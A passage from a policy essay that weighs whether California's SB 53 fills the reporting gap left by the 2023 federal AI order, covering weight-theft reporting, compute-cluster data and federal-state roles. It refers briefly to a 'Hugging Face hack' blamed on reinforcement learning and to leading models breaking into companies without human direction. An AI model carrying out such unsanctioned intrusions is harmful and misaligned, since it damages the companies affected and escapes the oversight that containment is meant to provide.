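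A state can compare what a developer publishes about the security of its model weights with what an employee reports, but it can't inspect the developer's facilities or know which foreign services are trying to break in. The FBI and the intelligence agencies can often find out, but they need the company to report suspicious events quickly. SB 53 doesn't make a theft reportable until it leads to serious harm, so California may have no report to forward until after the thieves have used the model.

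### Is the gap filled?

Some people argue that state law is enough because anyone, including federal officials, can read what developers publish. The Carnegie Endowment came close to this argument in October 2025, when it wrote that SB 53 "fills a void Congress has left open". Snow similarly told legislators that the federal government had provided no national framework for catastrophic risk, so California had established one. Officials in Washington can now read every large developer's framework without asking permission, and so can rival companies, journalists and foreign governments that want to write their own laws. The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex shows that outsiders read these documents closely.

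This argument holds for information that companies can safely publish, which the 2023 order would have kept confidential, but not for training plans or the details of dangerous tests. Even for information that can be published, publication works only if someone acts when a company breaks its commitments. The attorney general's silence in February may have been proper, but it left other developers with no guidance on what counts as a violation.

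The opposite view is that state law fails because only the federal government can use the missing information. Representative Ro Khanna, one of the California members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local after the hack that "the better way to regulate it is at the federal level". He wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blames for the incident. The strongest support for this view comes from the missing information about large computing clusters and foreign customers. A list of clusters is useful mainly to someone who can compare it with export records and intelligence, which no state can do.

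On hacking, this view is too pessimistic about the states. They run many of the systems that attackers will target, and they can act on a warning. The federal government can survey developers, but since January 2025 it has not used that power to collect regular reports on frontier models. Although a better state law could not make it do so, California might still collect information that the federal government doesn't want this year and may need later, provided the law lets the state share it.

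A more sceptical argument is that the gap was small to begin with, because the order delivered so little. Commerce sent out one survey and finished neither of its rules, and few if any models then on the market reached the compute threshold. On this view, California has replaced a barely started plan with a working law, and it is unfair to compare SB 53's results with reports that nobody filed.

This is mostly correct about 2024 but a poor guide to 2026, when leading models can break into companies without human direction. The order's duties were designed for models that did not exist yet, so they were bound to be of little use at first and to become more useful as developers trained larger models. If the 2024 rule had been in force, every company planning a training run above the threshold would have had to answer two rounds of federal questions between January and June 2026. The answers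 might not have prevented the Hugging Face hack, but the rule would have let Commerce regularly ask each developer how it contained its models during tests, and require an answer.
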